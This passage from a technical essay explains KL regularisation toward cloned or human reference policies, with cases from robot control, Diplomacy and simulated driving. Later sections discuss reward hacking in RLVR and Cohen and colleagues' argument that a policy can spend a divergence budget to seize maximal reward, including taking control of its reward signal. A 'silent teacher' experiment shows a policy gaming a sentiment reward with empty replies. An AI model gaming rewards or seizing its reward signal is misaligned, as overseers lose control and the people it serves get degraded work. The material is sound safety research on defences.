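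The sum constrains the policy only in recorded situations. If there are few enough situations to list, a team can choose a formula that sets the policy in the unrecorded ones. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin et al., 2023) adds one to every count, so the clone takes action a in situation s with probability (N(s,a) + 1)/(N(s) + A), where N(s,a) is the number of times the demonstrator took that action in that situation, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, and A is the number of possible actions. If there are four actions and the demonstrator took the same one on all six visits to a situation, that action gets a probability of 0.7 and the others get 0.1 each. In a situation the demonstrator never visited, each action gets 0.25. A neural network has no such rule, so its output in an unfamiliar situation depends on how it extrapolates.

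Extrapolation matters more here than in the earlier single-answer examples, because a policy's actions determine which situations it encounters next. A policy that is still poorly trained, or that finds a better route than the demonstrator's, spends much of its time in situations the demonstrations don't cover, and the penalty still applies there.

### Variance collapse in robot control

Motor commands are continuous numbers, so a cloned robot policy usually gives each command a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance a network computes from the situation. The variance should match the spread of the demonstrator's actions in recorded situations and be large in unfamiliar ones, which the recordings contain no information about. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that, for a simulated hand opening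 a door, the clone's variance was small along the demonstrations and close to zero away from them, where it kept falling as cloning continued. They attribute this to maximum likelihood, which makes the network use its limited capacity to fit the recorded actions, while nothing keeps the variance high elsewhere.

For a single command, the divergence between two Gaussians is

KL(π || π_ref) = log(σ_ref/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ_ref)²]/(2σ_ref²) − ½,

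where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the learned policy. The reference's variance is in the denominator. Suppose the learned policy has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and compare two references that both have mean 0.

| | Wide reference | Narrow reference |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reference | 1 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.9 | 128.3 |
| Gradient with respect to the learned mean | 0.5 | 500 |
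| Mean of the regularised optimum | 0.45 | 0.005 |

The last row assumes β = 1 and a reward of −5(a − 0.5)², which is highest at a = 0.5. The optimum moves nine-tenths of the way from 0 to 0.5 with the wide reference, but hardly leaves 0 with the narrow one. Staying near 0 is right if the demonstrator chose 0 every time. But if the demonstrations don't cover the situation, the network's 0 is a guess, and the narrow reference penalises departures from it a thousand times more heavily than the wide one. In the terms of the first section, the narrow reference then adds a very large hidden reward for copying an action that no demonstration supports.

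Rudner and colleagues tested the effect of variance alone by fixing the mean actions, which earned 60 percent of the best performance, and giving the reference constant variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and the returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

The obvious fixes did not solve the problem. Rewarding higher entropy during cloning raised the variance in scattered regions, but the variance stayed higher near the demonstrations than away from them. Penalising large network weights did not fix this pattern, and too strong a penalty made the clone fit the demonstrations poorly. Averaging an ensemble of networks did not fully prevent the collapse. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its gradient grows only as 1/σ_ref, but policies trained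 against a Laplace reference learned nothing useful on the hand tasks.

The remedy that worked was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar situations. With one recorded situation, whose similarity k to a new situation falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, the predicted mean is k times the recorded action and the variance is 1 − k². For a common choice of k, the variance is 0.22 at half a length-scale from the recorded situation and 0.9999 at three length-scales. The reference therefore has high variance by construction far from the recorded data.

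Rudner and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking tasks and on two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, turning a pen to a target angle and opening a door. Each walking task had 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps from a trained expert. The hand tasks had 25 demonstrations of 200 steps and gave a reward only for success. On the door task, the policy reached a stable success rate of 90 percent within 100,000 interactions. The previous best method, AWAC, needed four times as many, and most of the others learned nothing meaningful. On the walking tasks, the method did better than all the others they compared it with, including one that used the same learning algorithm with a neural-network reference. On one walking task, a single demonstration worked as well as all 15.

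To check whether the Gaussian process helped only by predicting better mean actions, they also ran the door task with its means throughout and changed only the variances. The means on their own succeeded about 80 percent of the time. With variances from neural-network methods, training reached at most 20 percent success and later deteriorated, whereas with the Gaussian process's own variances it reached nearly 100 percent. The network variances already had a floor of about 0.01. A floor keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards poor guesses about as strongly as towards well-supported actions.

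The drawback is computing time, which grows with the square of the number of recorded actions. With 1,000 recorded actions, a round of training on one walking task took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 it took 47.

A related method depends even more directly on the clone's behaviour away from the data. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson et al., 2023) rearranges the formula for the regularised optimum to obtain a reward from a clone. If p is a uniform distribution over actions, the reward β log(π_clone/p) makes the clone itself the optimum when p is the reference. Demonstrated actions earn a positive reward. Outside the data, the clone has to match p so that the reward is zero and the learner has a reason to return to familiar situations. If the clone's variance has collapsed there, it rewards unfamiliar situations too. With commands between −1 and 1 and a variance of 0.001,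 the clone's most likely action would earn 3.2β in a situation absent from the data. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) applies the method to large pretrained robot policies.

A wide reference avoids misleading the learner in new situations, but it doesn't offer guidance there either. This suits a task like opening a door, where the reward is reliable and the demonstrations mainly save time. It is a problem if the reference is meant to supply caution that the reward lacks, because the reward alone then guides the policy where there are no demonstrations. Bayesian imitation, which tracks uncertainty about the demonstrator, also has problems in new situations.

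### What cloning can guarantee

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that training with a cloned reference works under certain conditions. The demonstrations must be independent episodes of H steps from one fixed policy, τ, whose total reward is within ε_E of the best possible. Every policy that the cloning procedure considers must give every action at least some minimum probability in every situation. The set of these policies must not be too complex, and it must contain a version of τ modified to occasionally pick an action at random. This modification allows for demonstrators who always choose the same action in a given situation, since they would otherwise violate the minimum.

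With S situations and A actions, the add-one clone meets these conditions. With high probability, its divergence KL(τ || π_ref), summed over the steps of the demonstrator's episodes, is at most of order SAH/N for N demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no cloning method can do much better in general.

The clone's error enters the final result through a short argument. Let V(π) be a policy's expected total reward, and suppose training gets within ε_RL of the best penalised score. The demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates, so the trained policy's penalised score is at least V(τ) − β KL(τ || π_ref) − ε_RL. The penalty is never negative, so its plain reward is at least that high too. Its shortfall from the best possible reward V* is therefore bounded:

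V* − V(π) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + β KL(τ || π_ref).

This bound does not include the clone's errors on the learned policy's own actions, which caused the harm in the three-answer example, because the theorem measures plain reward and assumes that reward is correct. In that example, the trusted policy earns 0.22 on average and the policy trained against the imperfect clone earns 1.02, so by this measure the training succeeded. The guarantee is useful to a team that wants demonstrations to speed up learning, but it does not protect a team that added the reference because it distrusted the reward. Tiapkin and colleagues also extend the theory to rewards estimated from people's preferences, provided there are enough demonstrations and preferences to keep the errors in the reward small.

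The bound also shows how to set β. More demonstrations make the divergence smaller, so a stronger penalty can be used, and with β set this way, the number of interactions that guarantees a given accuracy falls in proportion to 1/N. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, while β is fixed, the regularised policy is strictly worse than the best policy whenever the reference gives any probability to a worse action. This follows from the closed form, which keeps some probability on every action the reference allows.

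The theorem is consistent with the robot experiments. The inequality holds even for a collapsed reference, because the demonstrator's episodes mostly avoid the situations in which the collapse occurs. But the inequality includes the training error, ε_RL, which exploding gradients can make very large. Giving every action a minimum probability limits the problem. The add-one clone never assigns an action a probability below 1/(N + A), so with 1,000 demonstrations and four actions the log-ratio at one step cannot exceed 6.9 nats. The narrow Gaussian in the table has no such limit, and its log-density is 125 nats lower at 0.5 than at its mean.

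### Human-regularised search in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's unit, and players can seldom advance without such help, but anyone can stop giving it at any time. In the no-press version the players cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through moves. If a game ends without a winner, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The average score is one-seventh, or 14.3 percent.

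Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a policy called DipNet to imitate the play in more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. Self-play made the agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker against agents that imitate people. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that is safe against any opponent. It lacks this guarantee in games that involve cooperation, because many different conventions work well among players who share them, and people use only a few.

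A clone has the right conventions but plays poorly. Clones in chess, Go and Diplomacy are weaker than the people whose games they copy, apparently because a network that predicts a move at a glance misses much of the planning behind it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added the planning with an algorithm called piKL. On each turn, it draws up to 30 likely actions for every player from the clone, and a second network estimates the score that each combination would lead to. The algorithm then plays the turn many times in simulation. In each round, every player chooses an action from a distribution that approaches

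π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is the action's average estimated score against the choices that the other players have made so far. This is the regularised optimum from the first section, except that Q changes as the other players adjust. The agent's final policy is the average over all the rounds.

Jacob and colleagues measured how often each policy's most probable order matched the human player's across 226 games, and each policy's score against six copies of the clone. At β = 0.1, piKL predicted people as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than search without a penalty and was about 6 percent more accurate. In chess, a standard search guided by a clone raised the accuracy of predicting strong club players' moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. That search implicitly penalises the forward KL, whereas piKL penalises the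 reverse. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical for their purposes.

### Training and the human tournament

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the search to self-play training, with the human clone as a fixed reference, and draws β from a distribution instead of using a single value. Each β represents a type of player, ranging from those who calculate (low β) to those who play by habit (high β).

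The agent assumes that other players may be of any type but plays its own moves at a low β, usually 0.0001. Suppose the clone makes one move a thousand times less often than another. For the policy to give both moves equal probability, the rarer one needs an advantage in expected score of 0.69 at β = 0.1, which is most of the score available in a game, but only 0.0007 at β = 0.0001. The penalty therefore hardly restricts the agent's own choices. It mainly affects the agent's predictions of other players' moves and the estimates of position value learned from those predictions in training. On the first turn, however, the agent plays at β = 0.01 so that its openings are varied and resemble human ones.

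Bakhtin and colleagues called the agent Diplodocus and trained two versions. They tested both in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Every game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a machine but not which one. They received hourly pay, which removed the incentive to collude for a prize. The tournament also included DORA, which had learned from scratch by self-play, and BRBot, which had learned the best response to opponents who play exactly like the clone. Each of the four agents played 50 games.

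| Agent | Other players during training | Score against other agents | Score against people | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | β of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | β of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | The clone | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, and the ranking covers the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games. Two people had higher averages than both versions of Diplodocus, but one played only two games and the other only one. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even show clearly that it is better than BRBot. The evidence that it is better than BRBot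 comes mostly from the games among agents, where the gap was ten points and the errors were small.

DORA's result is less likely to be due to chance. One of three expert players who reviewed anonymised games thought that DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people were likely to do. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Those are the mistakes to expect from an agent that has only played with itself. All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which version, however, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

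BRBot also used a human model, but it treated the clone as an exact model of human play. The clone blunders more often than people do, so a best response to it learns to rely on blunders that people seldom make. It also misjudges positions that a player can hold only by playing accurately, because the clone would lose them. Mixing in players with a lower β corrects this, since they keep human habits but avoid the worst moves.

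Starting from the clone does not keep an agent's play close to human play without a lasting penalty. An agent that began self-play with the clone's networks but had no penalty drifted away from human moves, and it scored 15 percent in the games among agents. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also kept the same human clone as the reference at every stage to prevent such drift.

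### Later agents and the reach of the data

Later Diplomacy agents kept the idea of regularising towards a human reference policy. Cicero, Meta's agent for the version of the game with negotiation, used a variant of piKL. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model towards the piKL formula, with DipNet as the human reference, and beat Cicero at no-press play using 1.5 percent as much training data. *Richelieu* (2024) instead improved a language-model agent through self-play without any human Diplomacy games, although its language model had learned from human text and so started with some human conventions.

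The cloned reference worked in Diplomacy and failed in the robot tasks largely because the learner stayed near the demonstrated states in Diplomacy but left them in the robot tasks. Every Diplomacy game starts from the same position, and when six of the seven players are people, the board tends to stay in positions like those in the archive of human games. In piKL the clone also proposes the candidate moves, so the search rarely has to evaluate a move to which the clone gives a probability near zero. In the door task, the demonstrations contained 5,000 actions for a hand with 28 joints, and a hand that fumbles immediately enters a state they don't cover.

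Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers by self-play with a penalty for deviating from a policy cloned from human driving. Over ten training runs, the penalty reduced the rate at which drivers reached their goals from 93.6 to 91.1 percent and raised the collision rate from 3.3 to 5.0 percent. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a large pretrained model of human traffic as the reference instead of a small cloned policy.

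In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human data would be enough. They cloned reference policies from 10 minutes to 30 hours of recorded driving, then trained policies for 20 billion simulated steps, rewarding them only for reaching the goal safely. They tested one simulated car at a time among vehicles that replayed their recorded human movements.

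| Human data in the reference | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Regularising towards a reference learned from half an hour of driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and using more data helped little further. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 percent. The regularised cars also kept longer distances from other vehicles and crashed less severely. The reference learned from 10 minutes of driving also reduced at-fault collisions, but it increased total collisions, and every reference made cars leave the road more often. Because the recorded vehicles could not react, the test measures how well a car fits in with human traffic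 but not how people would respond to it.

These policies must have met many situations outside half an hour of recordings, especially early in training, yet the training did not break down as it did in the robot tasks. One likely reason is that Cornelisse and colleagues use the forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), which for Gaussians divides by the learned policy's variance instead of the reference's. The narrow reference in the earlier table would then give a penalty of 13 nats instead of 128, and the gradient would be 50 however narrow the reference became. The trained policies stayed near the clones but drove much better, so the reward corrected at least some of the clones' mistakes. It is unclear how, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how much the result depends on the reference's entropy, which collapsed in the robot experiments.

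## A language model standing in for a trusted person

In Diplomacy and simulated driving, the reward was a fair measure of success, and the human reference added conventions that the reward left out. Teams that train language models often want the reference to protect against flaws in the reward that a capable policy could exploit. They hope that a policy kept close to a trusted person's behaviour won't exploit them. Cohen and colleagues named *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* after this principle, but they argue that it can fail when the reference is only a prediction of what the person would do, even an excellent one.

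### What a divergence budget guarantees

Suppose first that the reference is the trusted policy itself, and that the team sets a budget, meaning an upper limit on KL(π || π_ref). If the person would never take some action, any policy that takes it with positive probability has an infinite divergence, so no finite budget allows it. The protection is much weaker for an event with a small positive probability p. Raising its probability to q costs at least

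q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A policy can reach this minimum by multiplying the probability of each outcome in the event by one factor and the probability of each outcome outside it by another. The table gives the largest q that each budget allows.

| Probability under the reference | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
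| One in a trillion | 4.3% | 39% | 74% |

The largest q is roughly the budget divided by log(1/p), so making an event a thousand times rarer under the reference lowers the largest q only modestly. A budget of 10 nats is not unusual, since Ziegler and colleagues chose it as their target for cheerful text. The guarantee therefore depends on the reference's very small probabilities, which are the hardest to learn from demonstrations.

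Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a limit of this kind for policies that exploit errors in the reward. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier rewards answers that pass its checks. A wrong answer that passes is a hack. If K is the divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts, then the probability of a hack, p_H, satisfies

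|p_H − p_H,ref| ≤ √(K/2).

At 0.02 nats, the policy's hack rate can differ from the reference's by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. The earlier formula is tighter for rare events. Under it, a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 0.3 percent at 0.02 nats. Moya and colleagues also show that if training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, K cannot exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts at the start. If it accepts half of them, β must exceed 0.25 for the two results together to limit hacking at all.

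The limit is also relative to the reference's own hack rate, which may be high. In one of their experiments, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent answers that the verifier would reject. After further training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. If the fine-tuned model had reproduced its training mixture, a policy could make this shift with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats from that model, so a 10-nat budget would not have prevented it.

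### What imitation makes small

Training an imitator makes KL(τ || π_ref) small, but safety requires a small KL(π || τ). *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations are enough to evaluate a divergence averaged over the expert's actions, but evaluating the divergence in the opposite direction requires access to the expert's policy.

A team can measure KL(π || π_ref), but a small value doesn't guarantee that KL(π || τ) is small, even if KL(τ || π_ref) is also small, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In the two-action example from Cohen and colleagues in the first section, KL(π || τ) is infinite because the learned policy and the reference both occasionally take an action that the trusted policy never takes.

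The infinity matters once the policy has a budget, even though the policy otherwise takes the forbidden action very rarely. After a million recorded choices, none of them the forbidden action, the add-one clone from the previous section gives that action a probability of about one in a million. The clone's error is only about a millionth of a nat per choice, but a 10-nat budget allows the learned policy to take the forbidden action 76 percent of the time.

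If the same choice kept coming up and the reference still gave the policy's action a probability of one in a million, the policy would incur the penalty each time. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about an imitator that keeps updating on the history, and with that imitator the policy is penalised only once.

### Why a Bayesian imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

A Bayesian imitator spreads its belief over many candidate models of the person. Given the history h so far, its probability for an action a is the weighted average

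ξ(a | h) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(a | h),

where the sum runs over the candidates ν. A candidate's weight w(ν | h) is its initial weight times the probability it gave to the actions taken so far, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one. Cohen and colleagues use an idealised version called Solomonoff induction. Its candidates are all the programs that output probabilities, and a program ℓ bits long has an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations of the person's behaviour start with more weight.

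A candidate that predicts the person well has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens and pursues reward from then on. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, its initial weight is 2^(−20) of the original's, or about a millionth. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so this ratio doesn't change. Every candidate has such a twin, so when E happens, the twins together hold at least about a millionth of the total weight.

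The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least a millionth of the probability that the twins give it. A policy that behaves as the twins do has a total log-ratio of at most 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, however long it runs. Most of this accumulates at the start, because the imitator treats the policy's actions as evidence about the person. After a few reward-seeking actions, its weight moves to the twins and it assigns high probability to more such actions.

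The theorem generalises this argument. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U the quantity the agent maximises, and v any target below the best value it could achieve. If E has never happened before and happens now, some policy achieves more than v with

KL(π || ξ) ≤ Δ log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d.

The constant d covers the code for a search over policies, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. This bound comes from the proof; the theorem as stated has the looser Δ/log 2.

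If U is a sum of rewards, its program is very short. K(E) is small when the new event is easy to describe. The third term is harder to interpret. The search needs the number v ξ(h) to test whether a policy is good enough, and ξ(h), the probability of the whole history, is tiny. But v can be any value below the optimum, so we can choose v to make the product a round number. For a history with a probability near 2^(−1,000,000), a few bits specify the leading digits and about 20 more, plus some overhead, specify the exponent.

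The bound doesn't depend on the length of the agent's future or on how cautious the person is. As long as E is new, the twins keep just as much weight even if the person would never behave like them. The agent doesn't need luck either, because it can copy the reference without using any of its budget until a simple new event occurs, and then use the whole budget.

More demonstrations help by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, but this effect is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "the history has reached step T", which is always new when it happens and is only as complex as the number T. However long the record, some larger number has a short description, such as a power of ten. The agent must run long enough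 to reach that step, so the only new events in a short deployment might be more complicated ones. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Changing the measure of distance would not help. Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 on this distance would let a policy move 10 percent of its probability to the highest-scoring action even if the trusted person never takes it. They prove that under such a limit, any action whose probability rises is optimal for the flawed reward, even when the reference copies the person perfectly.

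How much the theorem matters in practice depends on quantities that nobody has measured. A budget of 10 nats is about 14 bits, far too few to describe a search over policies, so the bound gives no cause for alarm about a single short conversation. If the full description took 1,000 bits, the budget would have to be 693 nats. An agent allowed 10 nats per 256 tokens, or about 0.04 nats per token, would accumulate that much in about 18,000 tokens. The argument is therefore most relevant to agents that run for a long time.

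The theorem also assumes that near-maximal reward is bad and that the agent is capable enough to get it. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and keeps it at the maximum. The largest assumption is that the imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every program and cannot be computed exactly. A neural network keeps no explicit list of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They accept that this doesn't settle whether the theorem applies to real models, so they ran an experiment.

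### The silent teacher

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral, an open-weight language model trained to predict text. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral also served as the reference for the teacher's lines. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. Each time the student finished a reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. This reward is plausible because good teaching often pleases students, but most people wouldn't want a teacher who cared only about pleasing them.

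Cohen and colleagues could not make an ordinary fixed penalty work. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. They instead built a budget for the whole episode into the network. For each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use and mixes its output with Mixtral's accordingly. During training they raised the budget gradually to 10 or 20 nats. They did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others.

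With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to give empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more of them, and the policy switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After those, Mixtral also predicted empty replies, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy used nearly all of it on the same change but gave empty replies only part of the time.

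Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts. The margins in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats or Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% ± 4.1 | Mixtral, 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats or Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% ± 3.6 | Mixtral, 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| 20 nats or 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% ± 4.3 | 10 nats, 85.7% ± 4.0 |

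They then doubled the episodes to 512 tokens, kept the total divergence budgets the same and trained the policies further. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved. After the policy has used the divergence needed to switch behaviour, a longer conversation only gives it more time to benefit. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that practitioners watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

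The policy may also have moved far from real teachers, but this is less certain. If a policy always does something that the reference does in only one of every 22,000 conversations, its divergence from the reference is about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the policy's divergence from the process that produced the data exceeds 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral does not. Their premise is a guess about the data, since text collected from the internet may include broken transcripts and blank templates. If it does, some of the probability that Mixtral gave to silence was accurate.

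The experiment supports most of the steps in the theoretical argument. Mixtral assigned some probability to behaviour that a teacher would hardly ever show, it readily continued a simple pattern, and reinforcement learning amplified that pattern. But the theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple to describe because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this step. Silence is probably close to optimal for this reward, but its simplicity doesn't come from that instruction. Taking control of a reward signal would involve many complicated actions, and the experiment gives no evidence that a language model assigns appreciable probability to such plans merely because they serve a simple goal.

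### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, based on the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The reference is an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. It ranks its candidate models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Where the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

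Suppose the top set has two candidates, with the same probabilities that the trusted policy and its imperfect copy had in the first section.

| | A | B | C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | |
| Second candidate | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The imitator does not need to know which candidate is right. If the true policy is anywhere in the top set, the imitator's probability ν_α(a) is no higher than the trusted policy's for any action. Every log-ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as the log-ratio to the trusted policy, which gives

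KL(π || ν_α) ≥ KL(π || τ).

Any policy that stays within a budget relative to the imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to the person. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so a finite budget excludes such actions. In the terms of the first section, the hidden reward β log(π_ref/τ) is at most zero. The chance that the true policy ever drops out of the top set is at most α divided by that policy's initial weight, so a smaller α makes the guarantee more reliable but requires more questions.

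A policy regularised towards this imitator must also be able to decline to act. Otherwise it might be unable to stay within its budget, because the imitator can assign very low probability to every action. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving zero utility to any sequence the policy leaves unfinished, so that it acts whenever its budget permits. They also suggest having a person take over whenever it declines.

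The number of questions falls over time. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ_t³ over an unlimited future is at most

|A| α^(−3) (24/w(τ) + 12),

where w(τ) is the initial weight of the trusted policy. The imitator may keep asking for ever, but more and more rarely.

They illustrated this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each booking, the agent decides whether to require each of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. Each client has a separate probability for each feature, which can be one-third, two-thirds or 1, so there are 3¹² candidate models, or about half a million. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that someone is choosing with the wrong probabilities. The simulation was run 20 times for 32,768 steps, and about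 three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the person about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

The theoretical bound is far less encouraging. With α = 10^(−14), as in this example, and equal initial weights, it is about 2 × 10^50. A companion theorem bounds the probability of a bad event under the imitator in terms of its probability under the person, but that bound contains the same constant. Over a run of this length, it is below 1 only for events whose probability under the person is less than roughly e^(−6×10^19). The comparison of divergences above doesn't contain this constant, so it is the more useful guarantee for regularisation.

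Both results require the trusted policy to be one of the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic in many settings. Choosing α also requires an estimate of the prior weight on the unknown true policy, and they offer no general method for making one. The imitator is intractable with a rich class of models. They could not test it as a reference, and they leave open how to approximate it. A natural attempt would replace the top set with an ensemble of trained networks. Where catastrophe is possible, though, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the person's behaviour. Networks trained on similar data may share a mistake, and taking a minimum over them would not remove it.

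Asking for help could also become burdensome in long texts. If the candidates' disagreement leaves a 1 percent probability of asking at each token, the imitator completes a 1,000-token answer without asking for help in only about one of 23,000 attempts.

### Objections and related methods

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have thought of the steps, so a reward might extend to new situations better than a record of behaviour does. Another reader replied that anyone who can extrapolate a reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection. They expect their method to allow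 somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe, but say that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a more capable system achieves.

A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through changes too small for a person to notice. In both cases an optimiser searches within a small distance for a flaw in a learned model. The reader suggested measuring divergence at several scales, including in summaries of a text. The reasoning, still a conjecture, is that strange behaviour that adds little divergence at each token might look improbable in a summary.

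Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, have a tractable method that resembles the pessimistic imitator. It takes k models and assumes that some number s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it picks a model at random, samples an answer y and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

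The method abstains if it has accepted no answer after R rounds. When s is 1, a single round returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, except that the method abstains where the imitator would ask a question. With the two candidates above, the method would propose C 5.5 percent of the time and accept 18 percent of those proposals, so it would return C 1 percent of the time.

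The probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever set of answers counts as unsafe. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on image generation with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Their method returned no unsafe images over 30 prompts with s = 2. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round and on none with four. They call this a sanity check because the unsafe source gave its own images probability one, so it was easy to expose.

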